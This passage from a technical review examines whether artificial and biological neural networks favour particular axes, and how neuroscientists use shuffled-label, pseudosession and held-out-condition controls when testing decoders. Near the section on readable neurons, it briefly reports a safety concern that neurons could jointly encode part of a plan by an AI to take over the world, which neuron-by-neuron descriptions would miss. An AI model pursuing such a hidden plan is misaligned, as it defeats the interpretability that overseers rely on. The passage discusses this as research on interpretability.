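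Khosla and Williams then rotated one network's activity gradually, using fractional powers $Q^\alpha$ of a random rotation $Q$, which run from no rotation at $\alpha=0$ to the full rotation at $\alpha=1$. The score fell steadily as $\alpha$ increased for pairs of image classifiers trained from different random starting weights, in both early and late layers. It also fell for pairs with different architectures and for pairs trained on different image collections. If the axes were arbitrary, further rotation should make no systematic difference to the score. Khosla and Williams conclude that networks converge on similar axes more than expected by chance.

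The ReLU may cause part of that drop. After a ReLU, a neuron's responses are typically skewed, with many zeros and some large values. A rotated neuron sums many such responses, so its responses are usually more symmetric, and a skewed variable can't correlate perfectly with a symmetric one. Two networks could therefore match better in the neuron basis simply because both use ReLU. Untrained networks are a useful comparison because any alignment they show cannot come from learning.

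Brown and colleagues made that comparison with a similar matching score and found much less support for shared axes. They trained pairs of classifiers at up to 32 times the usual width. In theory, two infinitely wide networks must share a basis, because the randomness of their starting weights averages out. Across the widths they tried, the score hardly changed and stayed well below 1. Except in the narrowest networks, untrained pairs matched better than trained pairs.

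The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they use different baselines. Trained networks can match each other better than they match rotated copies, but less well than untrained networks match each other. So the axes of trained networks partly agree, but it isn't clear that training produces the agreement.

A basis can also matter to one network without being shared by others. In the retraining experiment mentioned earlier, Brown and colleagues rotated and froze the layers one after another, retraining the rest each time. The error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained. The network's axes were therefore privileged, although a network trained from other starting weights could do just as well with different axes.

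Two networks have more similar axes when the second copies the first's early layers. Brown and colleagues trained a second network on top of the first network's frozen early blocks, and sharing two blocks was enough to raise the matching score substantially.

### The activation function's axes

Neurons might be special axes because activation functions such as ReLU usually act on them one at a time. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) tested this on small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. Bird applied the activation function tanh along other directions instead of to each neuron. One network had 24 neurons and 48 such directions.

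For every pair of these directions, Bird rotated a cone through the plane they span and measured the fraction of activation vectors inside it at each angle. The cone extended about 26 degrees to either side of its centre. If the vectors cluster around the chosen directions, this fraction peaks each time the cone passes one.

Before training, the counts stayed low. After training, they peaked at the directions along which tanh acted, and the vectors did not cluster around the neurons' own axes. The cone contained around 90% of the data in some planes and almost none in many others. Bird used no activation function before the measured layer, so the limited range of tanh could not have shaped the vectors directly.

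This is stronger causal evidence than a rotation test alone, because changing the activation function moved the special axes. However, the networks were small, and Bird avoided training choices that might favour other axes, such as some optimisers and kinds of normalisation. In larger networks these influences may compete. Clustering around an axis also does not mean that the axis represents one concept. Bird notes that testing this requires dividing the data by concept and checking which axes each group clusters around.

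### Mixed selectivity in the brain

Many neurons in higher brain areas respond to several aspects of a task, a property called mixed selectivity. The neuron basis could still be special if these neurons fell into distinct types, each with its own mixture, so much of the dispute has been about whether neurons form clusters.

David Raposo, Matthew Kaufman and Anne Churchland argued against clusters in *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making* (2014). They recorded from the posterior parietal cortex of rats that judged the rate of clicks, flashes or both. Each neuron can be plotted as a point based on how strongly it preferred one choice and how strongly it preferred one sense. The points formed no apparent clusters, yet a linear decoder could read both the choice and the sense from the population.

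This kind of analysis is closely related to a rotation test. A random rotation replaces each neuron with a weighted sum of many neurons, so the resulting preferences are roughly Gaussian even if the original ones formed tight clusters. If the original preferences already follow a Gaussian distribution centered on zero, rotation leaves the distribution looking the same, and the preferences can't be used to distinguish the neuron basis from a random one.

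Later studies disagreed about how general the result was. In 2019, Junya Hirokawa and colleagues reported distinct clusters of neurons in the rat orbitofrontal cortex. Lorenzo Posani and colleagues later analysed more than 14,000 neurons from 43 regions of the mouse cortex in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*. They rarely found clusters within a single region, and those they found were mainly in primary sensory areas. Neurons did form clusters across the whole cortex, because response preferences differ between regions. A study that pools neurons from several regions may therefore find clusters that do not exist within any one of them.

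Cluster tests also depend on which variables the experiment includes. Neurons that show no clusters for choice and sense could still fall into types for a variable the experiment didn't vary. Finding no clusters is therefore weaker evidence than finding them.

### Comparing axes across brains

Another approach is to look for axes that different brains share. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024), Meenakshi Khosla, Alex Williams, Josh McDermott and Nancy Kanwisher found that brains consistently favoured certain axes in both vision and hearing. Artificial networks trained on natural images or sounds partly shared these axes.

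Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025), in *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*, developed a related test for functional MRI. They analysed scans of four people who had each seen thousands of natural images. The analysis covered three pathways of the visual cortex: the ventral stream, associated with recognising objects; the dorsal stream, with guiding actions; and the lateral stream, with motion and social information.

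They approximated the table of responses (images by voxels) as a product of two smaller tables, one giving each component's response to each image and the other giving its weight in each voxel. Neither table could contain negative numbers, and the method favoured sparse ones. Unlike principal component analysis, this method finds different components if the data are rotated. They then recorded how often each pair of images drove the same component most strongly, and compared the results between brains and artificial networks.

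In simulations, rotating the data lowered this similarity score but barely changed a conventional measure based on distances. On the real scans, image classifiers closely resembled all three pathways by conventional measures. By the new score, they clearly resembled the ventral stream but resembled the other two much less. Khosla and Williams had reached a similar conclusion using soft matching on the same image dataset. Soft matching also rated convolutional networks above transformers as models of the ventral stream. Linear prediction did not separate the models or the pathways.

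Such results show that the axes contain information that rotation-invariant measures discard, but not that single neurons are the units of the code. A voxel averages the activity of many cells, so voxel axes can be special because neighbouring cells have similar preferences. The search for components also assumes that the underlying responses are sparse and nonnegative, so it would be less informative about a brain region where they are not.

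### When an optimal code must use particular neurons

Mixed selectivity might suggest that the choice of axes is a historical accident. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, work out when it could not be. In a simple version of their theory, a population's activity $z$ must allow a linear readout $W$ to recover a set of targets $y$, at the lowest cost in activity and connection weights:

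$$\min_{W,\,z}\ \langle\|z\|^2\rangle+\lambda\|W\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad Wz=y,\quad z\ge 0$$

The angle brackets mean an average over inputs, and $\lambda$ sets the relative size of the penalty on the weights. The condition $z\ge0$ is included because firing rates can't be negative, and it rules out many rotations that would otherwise add no penalty.

The proof starts from the table of dot products between the activation vectors for every pair of inputs. When there are more neurons than inputs, choosing the best table is a convex problem, so any solution that no small change can improve is the best overall. Populations of the same size that share a table differ only by rotations and reflections. The remaining question is which of these rotations and reflections keep all activities nonnegative.

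Suppose two neurons each sometimes fire while the other is silent, so some responses lie on each axis. Any slight rotation then makes one of the activities negative, so the only allowed change is to swap the two neurons. If instead they always fire together, and neither rate is ever more than twice the other, all the responses lie at least 26.6 degrees from either axis. Rotating them by up to that angle changes the neurons' tuning but keeps the activities nonnegative and the dot products the same.

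For larger populations, Dorrell and colleagues prove a sufficient condition for every optimal code to contain the same tuning curves, in some order. The condition involves ellipsoids of any tilt that are centred on the average response and sized to just touch zero activity for every neuron. It holds if the observed responses spread widely enough to enclose at least one such ellipsoid and also meet a technical requirement on where the boundaries touch. Dorrell and colleagues suspect that the condition is also necessary, but have not proved it.

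The paper applies the result to grid cells, which fire when an animal is at any point of a regular lattice. Grid cells form modules, each with its own neurons and lattice spacing. In the model, two cells from different modules satisfy the condition unless one lattice frequency is close to a whole-number multiple of the other, in which case a mixed code can do as well.

A related theorem covers autoencoders with nonnegative hidden units that reconstruct linear mixtures of several sources. It gives a necessary and sufficient condition for each neuron to carry at most one source. The condition depends on whether extreme values of the sources occur in enough different combinations, and on how the sources are mixed in the input. Earlier versions of this model offered an explanation for why the entorhinal cortex sometimes has separate neurons for space and reward and sometimes neurons that respond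 to both. The same pressures can therefore produce either kind of neuron, depending on the data.

The theory also predicts when one variable should occupy two neurons. The retina has ON cells, which respond to increases in a signal, and OFF cells, which respond to decreases. For a nonnegative variable $I$, a single channel becomes optimal when

$$P(I=0)>\frac{\langle I\rangle^2}{\langle I^2\rangle}$$

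If $I$ is always 0 or 1, the right-hand side equals the probability that $I = 1$, so a single channel is best when $I$ is 0 more than half the time.

These results concern codes that are optimal under particular penalties. Real brains may fall short of the optimum or minimize other quantities, and neural populations usually have to represent more inputs than they have neurons. Checking the condition is also computationally hard in general. The theory is consistent with image classifiers not sharing a basis, because those networks have many layers and their training does not guarantee an optimum.

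### Where language models have a privileged basis

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, alternates attention layers with multilayer-perceptron (MLP) layers. Each layer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, which later layers read through linear maps. Rotating the stream and adjusting those maps to match leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so the architecture doesn't favour any axes in the stream. But inside an MLP layer, a nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron basis privileged.

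Training can still create special axes where the design has none. Brown and colleagues cite earlier work that found outlier features aligned with the residual stream's axes. They also cite evidence that transformers can learn rotationally invariant representations in the residual stream. A layer's design therefore gives a reason to expect special axes but doesn't determine where they are.

Arora and colleagues measured how much the choice of coordinates matters for tracing circuits, the small sets of units that drive a particular behaviour. They gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 prompts such as "The parents", where the next verb must be plural, and looked for the units that made it prefer the correct verb form. They then replaced the activity of all other units with averages. A faithful circuit should preserve the preference, and averaging the circuit's own units instead should remove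 it.

Circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the same layers' outputs. An MLP layer computes its output from its neurons by a linear map, so the difference suggests that mixing the neurons destroys the sparsity. However, the comparison doesn't test rotation alone, because the map also reduces the number of dimensions.

The comparison between neurons and sparse autoencoder features depended on how Arora and colleagues chose the units. Circuits made of neurons had to be somewhat larger when the team used a common method for estimating each unit's influence, but the difference disappeared when they used a method that replaces the model's nonlinearities with linear approximations during estimation. With the second method, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on examples held out from the search.

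### The debate over readable neurons

Many researchers had moved away from studying individual neurons because a single neuron often seemed to respond to unrelated things. A popular explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs several unrelated concepts into each neuron. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire could now understand most neurons, and that the field had misread its best-known evidence for superposition.

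The most famous example was a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata reinterprets it as a detector of V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes move its activity in the opposite direction. Cammarata interprets other neurons as having a meaning that branches out during training. For example, one language-model neuron responds to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself", although the last phrase does not contain "iy".

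The essay includes a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Since neurons in such models can have positive or negative activity, the audit counts each sign, or pole, separately. IBTimes UK reports its estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, roughly 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are still unexplained. For the older GPT-2 XL, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata found one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons. Since the model is the same, the rise reflects better tools and a different idea of what counts as an explanation.

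Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look like mixtures, according to IBTimes UK. A loose definition is a serious problem for any headline percentage of such neurons, because a broad enough description can cover almost any set of inputs. Prediction is a better test. For example, the description "V shapes" is informative if it also correctly predicts which faces and objects leave the neuron silent.

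In Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested individual neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token (a word or part of one) through only some of its MLP blocks. They had AI agents write descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, another model was 95% accurate at telling random text from passages where the neuron fired. This is an easy test, since most random text has nothing to do with the description. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

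Tigges and colleagues also found that silencing the weakest 92.2% of activations in those blocks raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons on each token, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose about twentyfold. Tracing a prediction in a larger model therefore requires examining many more neurons.

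*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, examines what neurons add to the model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron responds both to text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to text about the author of a Gospel, and in both cases it promotes the word "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning, because a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

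### Readable, unique and complete

Even when a neuron has a clear description, other directions may have descriptions that are as clear or clearer. Neurons and autoencoder features gave equally sparse circuits, so sparsity on that task does not favour either set of units. Readability alone is also weak evidence, because sparse autoencoders find features that look interpretable even in networks with random weights. The percentage of readable neurons supports the claim that neurons are special axes only if it exceeds the percentage of readable random directions, assessed in the same way.

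An accurate description can also be incomplete. Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their influence when strongly active, which is also when descriptions of them work best. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles. If the GPT-2 XL sample is representative, about 92,000 of that model's 307,200 neurons lack a single main meaning.

A complete list of what each neuron represents could still miss what neurons do together. In one example that Arora and colleagues traced, Llama had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons, picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups. Scaling the activity of five of the groups up or down changed the model's top answer in line with their descriptions, but scaling the group for the general concept of a state did not. Shone and Dunlap likewise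 report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent related concepts.

Nanda's concern about safety follows from this. Hindustan Times illustrates it with a neuron for pointed objects that could combine with a neuron for socks to form part of a plan to take over the world. Correct descriptions of both neurons would not reveal the plan.

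## Shuffled-label controls in neuroscience

Tests of axes matter only if the activity contains information about the variable. A decoder can score above 50% by chance, so experimenters repeatedly shuffle the labels and refit the decoder to measure how often chance alone produces a score at least as high.

### The permutation test step by step

Suppose an experimenter records 40 trials, 20 with cats and 20 with dogs, and measures accuracy by cross-validation. That means splitting the trials into, say, ten parts, training the decoder on nine, testing it on the tenth, and repeating this until every trial has served as a test trial. The permutation test then runs as follows:

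1. Compute the accuracy with the real labels.
2. Put the labels in a random order, leaving the activity as it is.
3. Repeat the whole analysis with the shuffled labels and record the accuracy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $m$ shuffles, and count the number $b$ that score at least as well as the real labels.
5. Compute $p = (b+1)/(m+1)$.

If 29 of 999 shuffles match or exceed the real score, $p$ is (29 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.03. Adding one to each number counts the real ordering as one of the possible orderings, so $p$ can never be zero. With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible $p$ is 0.01.

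The null hypothesis is that the labels are *exchangeable* given the activity. If $h_i$ is the activation vector on trial $i$ and $y_i$ its label, then for every reordering $\pi$ of the trials

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid h_1,\dots,h_n) = P(y_{\pi(1)},\dots,y_{\pi(n)} \mid h_1,\dots,h_n)$$

Under the null hypothesis, every ordering of the labels is equally likely given the activity. The real ordering is then equivalent to another random draw, so its score is equally likely to take any rank among the $m+1$ scores (ties only make the test more conservative). This holds for any decoder. One that fits poorly makes the test less likely to detect information but doesn't produce extra false positives.

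The shuffled-label control comes from classical statistics. Golland and Fischl (2003) applied it to classifiers that separate two groups of medical scans, where studies have many measurements but few people.

Step 3 has to include everything that uses the labels, such as choosing which neurons to analyse. Suppose 1,000 neurons carry no information and the experimenter uses each one alone to guess the animal on all 40 trials. About 40 of the neurons will get 26 or more right by luck. A decoder built from those 40 neurons will score well even under cross-validation, because the experimenter used the test trials to choose them. If the experimenter keeps the same neurons for the shuffled labels, the shuffled decoders lack that advantage, so the real decoder will tend to score higher even though the neurons carry no information. Choosing neurons again for each shuffle gives every decoder the same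 advantage.

### Chance level in small samples

With two equally common classes, the nominal chance level is 50%, but small samples stray far from it. If a decoder guesses at random on 40 trials, the binomial formula gives the probability of at least 26 correct:

$$\sum_{k=26}^{40}\binom{40}{k}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{40} \approx 0.040$$

For 25 correct it is 0.077, so 26 (65%) is the first count with a one-sided $p$ below 0.05. More trials lower the bar:

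| Trials | First count with $p<0.05$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 75% |
| 40 | 26 | 65% |
| 100 | 59 | 59% |
| 200 | 113 | 56.5% |
| 500 | 269 | 53.8% |

In *Exceeding chance level by chance*, Combrisson and Jerbi (2015) trained three kinds of classifier on 100 datasets of pure noise. In small datasets, two-class accuracy reached 70% or more. Changing the number of cross-validation folds didn't help, nor did repeating the cross-validation 20 times. Holding out one trial at a time made the accuracies vary even more. They found similar scores in real brain activity recorded before a stimulus, when there should have been nothing to decode. The labels were arbitrary for four people and matched the upcoming events for another four.

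The binomial formula is an approximation, because it assumes that whether each guess is correct is independent of the others. Suppose a decoder trained on other data labels 20 of the 40 test trials "cat" and 20 "dog". Since the true labels are also split evenly, each cat it calls a dog comes with a dog it calls a cat, so mistakes come in pairs. Shuffling the labels then gives 26 or more correct 5.6% of the time, compared with 4.0% under the binomial formula, so 26 correct is not significant at 0.05 when tested against the shuffles.

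Cross-validation adds further dependence between trials, since each trial helps train the decoders tested on other trials. It can also push the chance level below 50%. If the experimenter holds out one of the 20 cat trials, the training set contains 19 cat trials and 20 dog trials. A decoder that ignores the neural activity and predicts the more common training label will wrongly predict "dog". It will also get each dog trial wrong when that trial is held out, so it scores 0 out of 40. Real decoders rarely score that low, but Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience*, drew attention to below-chance accuracies in small samples with weak effects.

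A permutation test accounts for all of this because the shuffled decoders go through the same cross-validation and have the same biases. Combrisson and Jerbi found that, on pure noise, the permutation test's thresholds were close to the binomial ones and slightly stricter in small samples. Lecture slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health recommend a binomial test for decoding without cross-validation and a permutation test for decoding with it.

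### Slow drift

Shuffling labels can give a misleading p-value when the experiment could not have produced the shuffled orderings. If a session has four cat trials followed by four dog trials, and a neuron's recorded rate falls steadily because the electrode is slipping, a threshold on the rate separates cats from dogs perfectly. There are 70 ways to order four cats and four dogs, and a threshold would do so in only two of them (all cats first or all dogs first). The permutation test therefore gives $p$ = 2/70, or 0.03, even though the neuron's firing doesn't depend on the animal.

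The shuffled scores come out too low because both the labels and the activity change slowly. Shuffled labels change often from trial to trial, and slowly changing activity can't track them. Drift alone wouldn't cause this problem. If the experimenter had picked the order at random from all 70 possible orders, the labels would have been exchangeable however much the neuron drifted.

A well-known dispute about electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity from the scalp, concerned this problem. In 2017, Concetto Spampinato and colleagues reported that they could tell which of 40 categories of object a person was looking at with about 83% accuracy. They had shown all the pictures of each category in a single block. In *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments* (2020), Ren Li and colleagues argued that the decoder was identifying the block, since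 the test trials came from the same stretch of recording as the training trials. When Li's team showed the pictures in random order, accuracy fell to around chance. Reanalysing the original data could not have settled the dispute, because each category appeared in only one block.

Slow variables also occur without blocks. Many neuroscientists believed that neurons in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, represent *action values*, meaning how much reward an animal expects from each action. Their evidence was that the neurons' firing correlated with values estimated from the animal's choices. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) applied the same analysis to simulated neurons whose firing rates wandered at random. The analysis classified 42% of them as action-value neurons, compared with just under 10% expected by chance. It also classified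 36% of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats as action-value neurons, even though the action values came from simulated sessions. Lengthening the experiment by doubling the number of blocks did not lower the error rate.

Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, measured how often various methods fail in this way. He simulated ten neurons whose activity drifted slowly over 200 trials and tried to predict an unrelated variable from them. The variable either switched between two values in blocks or drifted continuously.

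| Method | False positives, block variable | False positives, continuous variable |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test that assumes independent trials | 100% | 100% |
| Cross-validation, random test trials | 100% | 100% |
| Cross-validation, consecutive test trials | 54% | 92% |
| Cross-validation, testing only on later trials | 1% | 61% |
| Shifting in time (conservative version) | 2.7% | 2.9% |

With cross-validation, a false positive means that the neurons appeared to improve the prediction. Holding out trials does not protect against drift, because a trend learned from some trials often still holds for neighbouring ones.

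The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes an example of this error from a satirical study, in which Guido Meijer found that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency.

### Shuffles that respect the design

The remedy is to compare the real labels only with labels that the experiment could have produced. Harris prefers the *pseudosession* method, in which the experimenter reruns the random procedure that generated the labels to get a new sequence for a whole session, then refits the decoder to it. In the session with four cats and four dogs, suppose the only random choice was which animal came first. Then only two sessions are possible, and the drifting neuron decodes both perfectly, so $p$ is 1.

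Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025) used this method in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, for which 12 laboratories recorded from 139 mice. A picture appeared on the left or right of a screen, and in each block of trials it appeared on one side 80% of the time. To test whether a region's activity carried information about the picture's side, they typically compared the real session with 200 pseudosessions. A companion paper, *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, applies the method to individual decoder weights, counting a weight as significant if it lies outside the middle 95% of the weights fitted to pseudosessions. A decoder can use a neuron only to cancel noise, so a significant weight doesn't show that the neuron itself carries information about the variable.

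Pseudosessions require a variable that the experimenter randomised, so they can't be used for an animal's own choices or running speed. Harris and Miller (2023), in *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series*, extend the idea to experiments in which the stimuli depend on what the animal did earlier. For behaviour that nobody randomised, there are three main alternatives.

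**Shuffling labels within blocks** removes differences between blocks from the comparison, but it assumes that nothing drifts inside a block. Action values do change within a block as the animal learns, and Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found that the method still misclassified unrelated neurons. Shuffling also has no effect if the label stays constant within each block.

**Shifting in time.** In Harris's *linear shift*, the experimenter predicts the middle part of the behaviour from the activity recorded at the same time, then from activity recorded earlier or later. With shifts of up to 19 trials either way, the unshifted prediction must be more accurate than all 38 shifted ones to reach $p$ = 0.05. This significance level is guaranteed only if one of the two series is *stationary*, meaning that it has no consistent trend from the start of a session to its end. In simulations with a real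 relationship, the method detected it every time when the variable came in blocks and 89% of the time when it was continuous. A *circular* shift saves data by wrapping the end of the recording round to the beginning, but this creates a sudden jump where the two ends meet, which worsens the shifted predictions and produces many more false positives.

In a session-swapping control, the experimenter tests whether neural activity predicts behaviour from its own session better than behaviour from other sessions. Harris recommends at least five sessions, which allow 120 ways to pair activity with behaviour. The sessions must be comparable, because a gradual decline in both recording quality and performance could create a correlation between activity and behaviour across sessions.

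*Can a mouse understand the crypto market?*, published by Peer Community in Neuroscience, reports that swapping sessions and linear shifts both cut the number of "cryptocurrency neurons" to acceptable levels. The outcome for action values is less settled. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein reanalysed one set of recordings from the basal ganglia, which include the striatum, the share of action-value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6%. Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, then applied similar tests to a larger set of their own rat recordings. With pseudosessions, they found more action-value neurons than expected by chance in every region they tested except the dorsolateral striatum. Swapping sessions gave lower numbers, but still above chance in several regions, including parts of the striatum.

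Shin and colleagues also argue that these tests can be too strict. In their experiments, the better side always switched at the start of a new block, and blocks lasted about 40 trials, so action values in any two sessions tended to rise and fall together or in opposition. A real action-value neuron would therefore predict the action values of another session almost as well as those of its own. In the eight-trial session, which is the extreme case, even a perfect cat neuron would get $p$ = 1. But their pseudosessions relied on a fitted model of the rats' learning, so the pseudosession test lacks the guarantee that a known random procedure provides. The reanalysis makes it hard to maintain that drift explains all the action-value signals, though it may well explain many of them.

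Labels sometimes need to be shuffled by stimulus rather than by trial. Suppose an experiment shows five photographs of cats and five of dogs, each 20 times. A neural population that only distinguishes the photographs, like the retina, will pass a permutation test that shuffles trials. If the experimenter instead reassigns whole photographs to two classes of five, there are 252 possible splits. When the responses to the photographs differ in at least nine dimensions, a linear decoder can learn any of these splits, so its accuracy on the real one won't be unusually high.

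### Confounds that shuffling leaves intact

Shuffling the labels breaks every link between them and the neural activity, including links through confounding variables. A decoder that relies on a confounding variable will therefore still outperform decoders trained on shuffled labels.

Michael Todd, Leigh Nystrom and Jonathan Cohen showed in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis* (2013) that decoding is more vulnerable to confounds than older methods of analysing brain scans. For example, participants might apply one of two rules, A or B, with half of them 50 milliseconds slower with A and the other half 50 milliseconds slower with B. If a brain region is more active the longer a person spends on a trial, the average difference in its activity between the rules is zero across the group, so a conventional group comparison correctly finds no effect. But a decoder can use the difference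 within each participant to tell the rules apart. Its accuracy is above chance whichever rule is slower, so the group average is also above chance.

In their own experiment, Todd and colleagues could decode the rule from the prefrontal cortex, but not after they used regression to remove the effect of reaction time. Reaction time could therefore explain the decoding. The region may still carry information about the rule, because a difference in how the brain handles the two rules might itself make responses to one of them slower.

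Another option is to sort the trials by reaction time and shuffle labels only among trials with similar times. The null hypothesis is then that the labels are exchangeable given the activity and the reaction time. This works only if both labels occur at each reaction time. In the earlier example, where every red apple was ripe and every green one unripe, shuffling ripeness among apples of one colour would change nothing, and no test could separate the two variables.

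Studies of action values have a similar problem, separate from drift. An animal can learn which action to prefer without computing what each is worth. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated such an animal, with neurons that encoded only its probability of choosing one action. The standard analysis classified 38% of them as action-value neurons, because that probability correlates with the values a researcher would estimate from the animal's behaviour. Swapping sessions doesn't help, because the neurons' activity really is related to behaviour in their own session.

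### Many regions and many people

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead Atlantic salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. They then ran a standard analysis on each voxel. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 responded significantly to the photographs at $p$ < 0.001, including a small cluster in the brain. About eight would be expected by chance if the noise had met the test's assumptions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains that the error came from not correcting for multiple comparisons. When Bennett and colleagues made that correction, no significant voxels remained.

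Decoding studies face the same problem when they fit a separate decoder to each region. With 200 regions and a threshold of 0.05, about ten will pass by luck. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.00025. A permutation test needs at least 3,999 shuffles to reach that level. A less demanding approach is to apply each shuffle to all regions at once and record only the highest accuracy. A region then counts as significant if its real accuracy exceeds 95% of these maxima. Neither correction deals with drift, because both assume that each region's test is valid.

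Researchers commonly compute one decoding accuracy per participant and use a t-test to check whether the average exceeds chance, or 50%. Carsten Allefeld, Kai Görgen and John-Dylan Haynes pointed out in *Valid population inference for information-based imaging* (2016) that a significant result shows only that some people have the information. In an ordinary t-test, the effect may be positive in some people and negative in others, so a positive average describes the population's overall tendency. But a person's true decoding accuracy can't be below chance, because a brain region can't contain less than no information. The true average is therefore above chance whenever some people's accuracy is, even if everyone else's is at chance.

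For example, suppose 4 of 20 participants have a true accuracy of 75% and the other 16 are at 50%, so the average is 55%. With 100 test trials each, the t-statistic would typically be about 2, enough to pass a one-sided test at 0.05, although the region carries no decodable information in 80% of the participants. Allefeld and colleagues proposed testing how common the information is instead. Their method uses permutations and the lowest accuracy in the group to test, for instance, whether the region carries the information in more than half of the population.

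### What a significant result supports

If the shuffles match the design and the experimenter has dealt with confounds, a significant result is good evidence that information about the variable is present. Any evidence about the information's format comes from the choice of decoder, not from the shuffling, and even with a linear decoder a significant score may be only weak evidence. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that accuracy is often significant but far from perfect, so it is hard to tell whether the errors come from noisy measurements or from classes that really overlap. The test also provides no evidence that the brain uses the information, since shuffling changes the experimenter's labels and not the brain's activity.

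Nor can it favour a basis. Let $T(H,y)$ be the cross-validated accuracy for a table of activity $H$, with one row per trial, and labels $y$. Re-expressing the activity with an invertible matrix $A$ turns $H$ into $HA^\top$. If the decoder's predictions don't depend on the coordinates, as with least squares when there are more training trials than neurons, then for every ordering $y'$ of the labels

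$$T(HA^\top, y') = T(H, y')$$

Changing the basis leaves the real score and the score of every shuffle the same, so the count $b$ and $p$ don't change either. With a ridge penalty, however, stretching the axes can change $p$ without adding or removing any information.

*Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) describes the usual label shuffle and a second test that, unlike the first, depends on the basis. The second test keeps the labels and shuffles each feature separately among trials of the same class. In neural data, this preserves how each neuron responds to cats and dogs but destroys the correlations between neurons. In the first example of neurons A and B, decoding was perfect because A − B cancelled a shared fluctuation. If that fluctuation is spread evenly over its range, shuffling each neuron's responses within each class lowers the best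 possible accuracy from 100% to 75%. With A − B and A + B as the axes, the same shuffle leaves accuracy at 100%, because A − B never varies within a class. The drop in the neuron basis shows that the decoder was using correlations between A and B, but not that the brain uses either set of axes.

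## Held-out conditions in neuroscience

A decoder can outperform its shuffled-label controls by learning each condition of an experiment separately. Suppose a monkey works in two contexts, each with rewarded and unrewarded trials, for a total of four conditions. Ordinary cross-validation tests a context decoder on new trials from the same four conditions used in training. The decoder can then identify the context even if rewarded and unrewarded trials within it evoke completely different activity.

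A stricter test holds out whole conditions. The experimenter trains the decoder to tell the contexts apart on rewarded trials only, then applies it unchanged to unrewarded trials. The decoder succeeds only if activity differs between the contexts in a similar way with and without a reward. Success therefore supports a claim about the format of the context information as well as its presence. Researchers can test artificial networks in the same way, for example by applying a trained probe to images in a new visual style.

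### Three measures of geometry

In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) use the term cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) for accuracy on held-out conditions. They first list every way to split the conditions into two equal groups. Each split, or *dichotomy*, defines a yes-or-no variable. Eight conditions have 35 dichotomies, only a few of which match variables the experimenter had in mind.

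To compute CCGP for one dichotomy, they train a linear decoder on some conditions from each side and test it on the rest. They repeat this for all $K$ ways of choosing the training conditions and average the accuracies:

$$\text{CCGP}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{accuracy on the conditions outside }S_k\text{ of a decoder trained on }S_k$$

With eight conditions, they train on three from each side and test on the remaining pair, so $K$ is 4 × 4, or 16.

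The *parallelism score* measures the geometry directly, without a decoder. Let $f(c)$ be the average activation vector in condition $c$. Each condition $p_i$ on one side of the dichotomy has a partner $q_i$ on the other, and the direction from one to the other is

$$v_i=\frac{f(p_i)-f(q_i)}{\lVert f(p_i)-f(q_i)\rVert}$$

The score is the average cosine between all pairs of these directions. Since it isn't obvious which conditions to pair, Bernardi and colleagues try every pairing (24 for eight conditions) and keep the highest average.

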